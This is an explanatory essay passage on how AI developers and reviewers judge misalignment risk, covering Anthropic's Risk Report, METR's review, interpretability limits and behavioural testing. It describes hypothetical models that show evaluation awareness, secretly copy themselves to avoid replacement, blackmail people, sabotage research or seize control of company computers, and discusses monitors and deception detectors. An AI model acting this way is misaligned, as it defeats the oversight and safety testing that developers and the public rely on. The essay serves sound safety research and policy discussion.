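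### What companies rely on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are safe enough to use. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of the finished models. Evidence from inside the models can contribute to that assessment, but none of the four arguments requires a complete account of how a model works.

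The limitations Anthropic lists include two familiar problems with finite testing: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected. Underestimating evaluation awareness could also weaken more than one of the four arguments at once, since much of what the company knows about its earlier models comes from similar tests.

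In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks of it.

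The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

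Jurkovic and colleagues were therefore relying mostly on limits to what the models *could* do, where Hubinger thinks behavioural tests can work fairly well. They were much less confident in the evidence about what the models *would* do. Limits on capability are a reasonable basis for judging current models, but they become a weaker one as models become more capable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra makes the broader complaint that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

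Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

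Translating internal activity into text has gone better, according to Lindsey, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors use white-box access, but they are not faithful explanations in the sense used earlier. They can be useful if their translations are right often enough, even when nobody knows how the model gets from one thought to the next. To find out how often the translations are right, researchers have to compare them with something else, most obviously the model's subsequent behaviour.

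### The case for behavioural evidence

Many researchers still prioritise behavioural tests, partly because internal methods are limited. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) write that "at present, practically all useful assessments are behavioral". They don't think anyone understands models' internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them, though their claim doesn't rule out that internal methods could improve.

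They also strongly criticise much of the behavioural work. Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to the model and asking what it would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An AI agent in a real office would have to gather those facts from a mix of material, including an email about the new version, messages between colleagues arranging lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer it a yes-or-no choice, and it would have to run commands to copy itself.

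The questionnaire and the office are different histories, and the policy π(*a* | *h*) can be very different for each. Even a perfect record of the model's answers to questionnaires could therefore leave out most of what matters about the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence for a difference is preliminary. Their remedy is still behavioural, because a tester can put an agent in a realistic office and watch what it does.

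In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about what behavioural testing could achieve if researchers invested heavily in it. He points out that most of what people know about each other's psychology comes from behaviour, even though controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive and restricted by ethical rules. By contrast, researchers can test an AI on an enormous range of prompts at computer speed, and have other AIs do much of the work. If they find it blackmailing someone, they can vary the situation thousands of times to isolate the cause.

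He uses "accessible behavioral profile" to mean a model's behaviour on every input that is safe and available for testing, and imagines a button that displays a summary of it. Developers could press the button after every change to a model to see its effect. With enough such data, researchers might develop theories of AI psychology that predict behaviour in new situations, much as people use ideas like integrity and narcissism to predict each other's behaviour. Such a theory would give researchers a reason to expect a pattern to continue, which test results alone don't provide, and it wouldn't require anyone to read the weights.

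But the profile has a gap that more computing power can't close, and Carlsmith considers it the central problem. Suppose a model runs a company's computers and has a real chance to take control of them permanently. Nobody can safely test whether it would take that chance, because failing the test would mean actually taking control. Developers have to infer the answer from how it behaves in safer situations, and they have to get it right the first time. As models become more capable, more situations become dangerous, so fewer tests are safe.

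In principle, testers could get round this by reproducing the dangerous input exactly inside a sealed system. But they would have to fake everything the model could check, including how the outside world responds to each of its actions, and a capable model might notice a mistake. Carlsmith doesn't expect behaviour alone to be enough, and thinks the most promising approaches will combine it with tools for understanding what happens inside the model.

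Behavioural evidence is also easier for people to understand, regardless of how well it measures a policy. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers what would persuade a company to stop using a model. Suppose a deception detector reacts strongly whenever the model gets a fake opportunity to escape, but the model has never done anything wrong that a person can point to. The essay argues that this is unlikely to convince enough people to take drastic and expensive action, even if the detector is very well supported, and that the evidence has to rest at some point on behaviour that many people can recognise as bad.

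This prediction about people could be wrong. One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their results better. Redwood Research also accepts that internal evidence could be enough if it had a good record of predicting behaviour. Even if the prediction is right, the detector could still be correct, and a company might keep using a dangerous model because the only evidence against it was hard to explain.

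Internal methods can still be useful even when they don't persuade outsiders. Staff who trust the detector could take extra precautions, or use it to test ways of removing the problem. If a model has sabotaged some research, internal evidence might help show whether the sabotage was deliberate. Most usefully, an internal method might lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, which anyone can see. Redwood Research adds that the researchers must be able to show they didn't search too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned.
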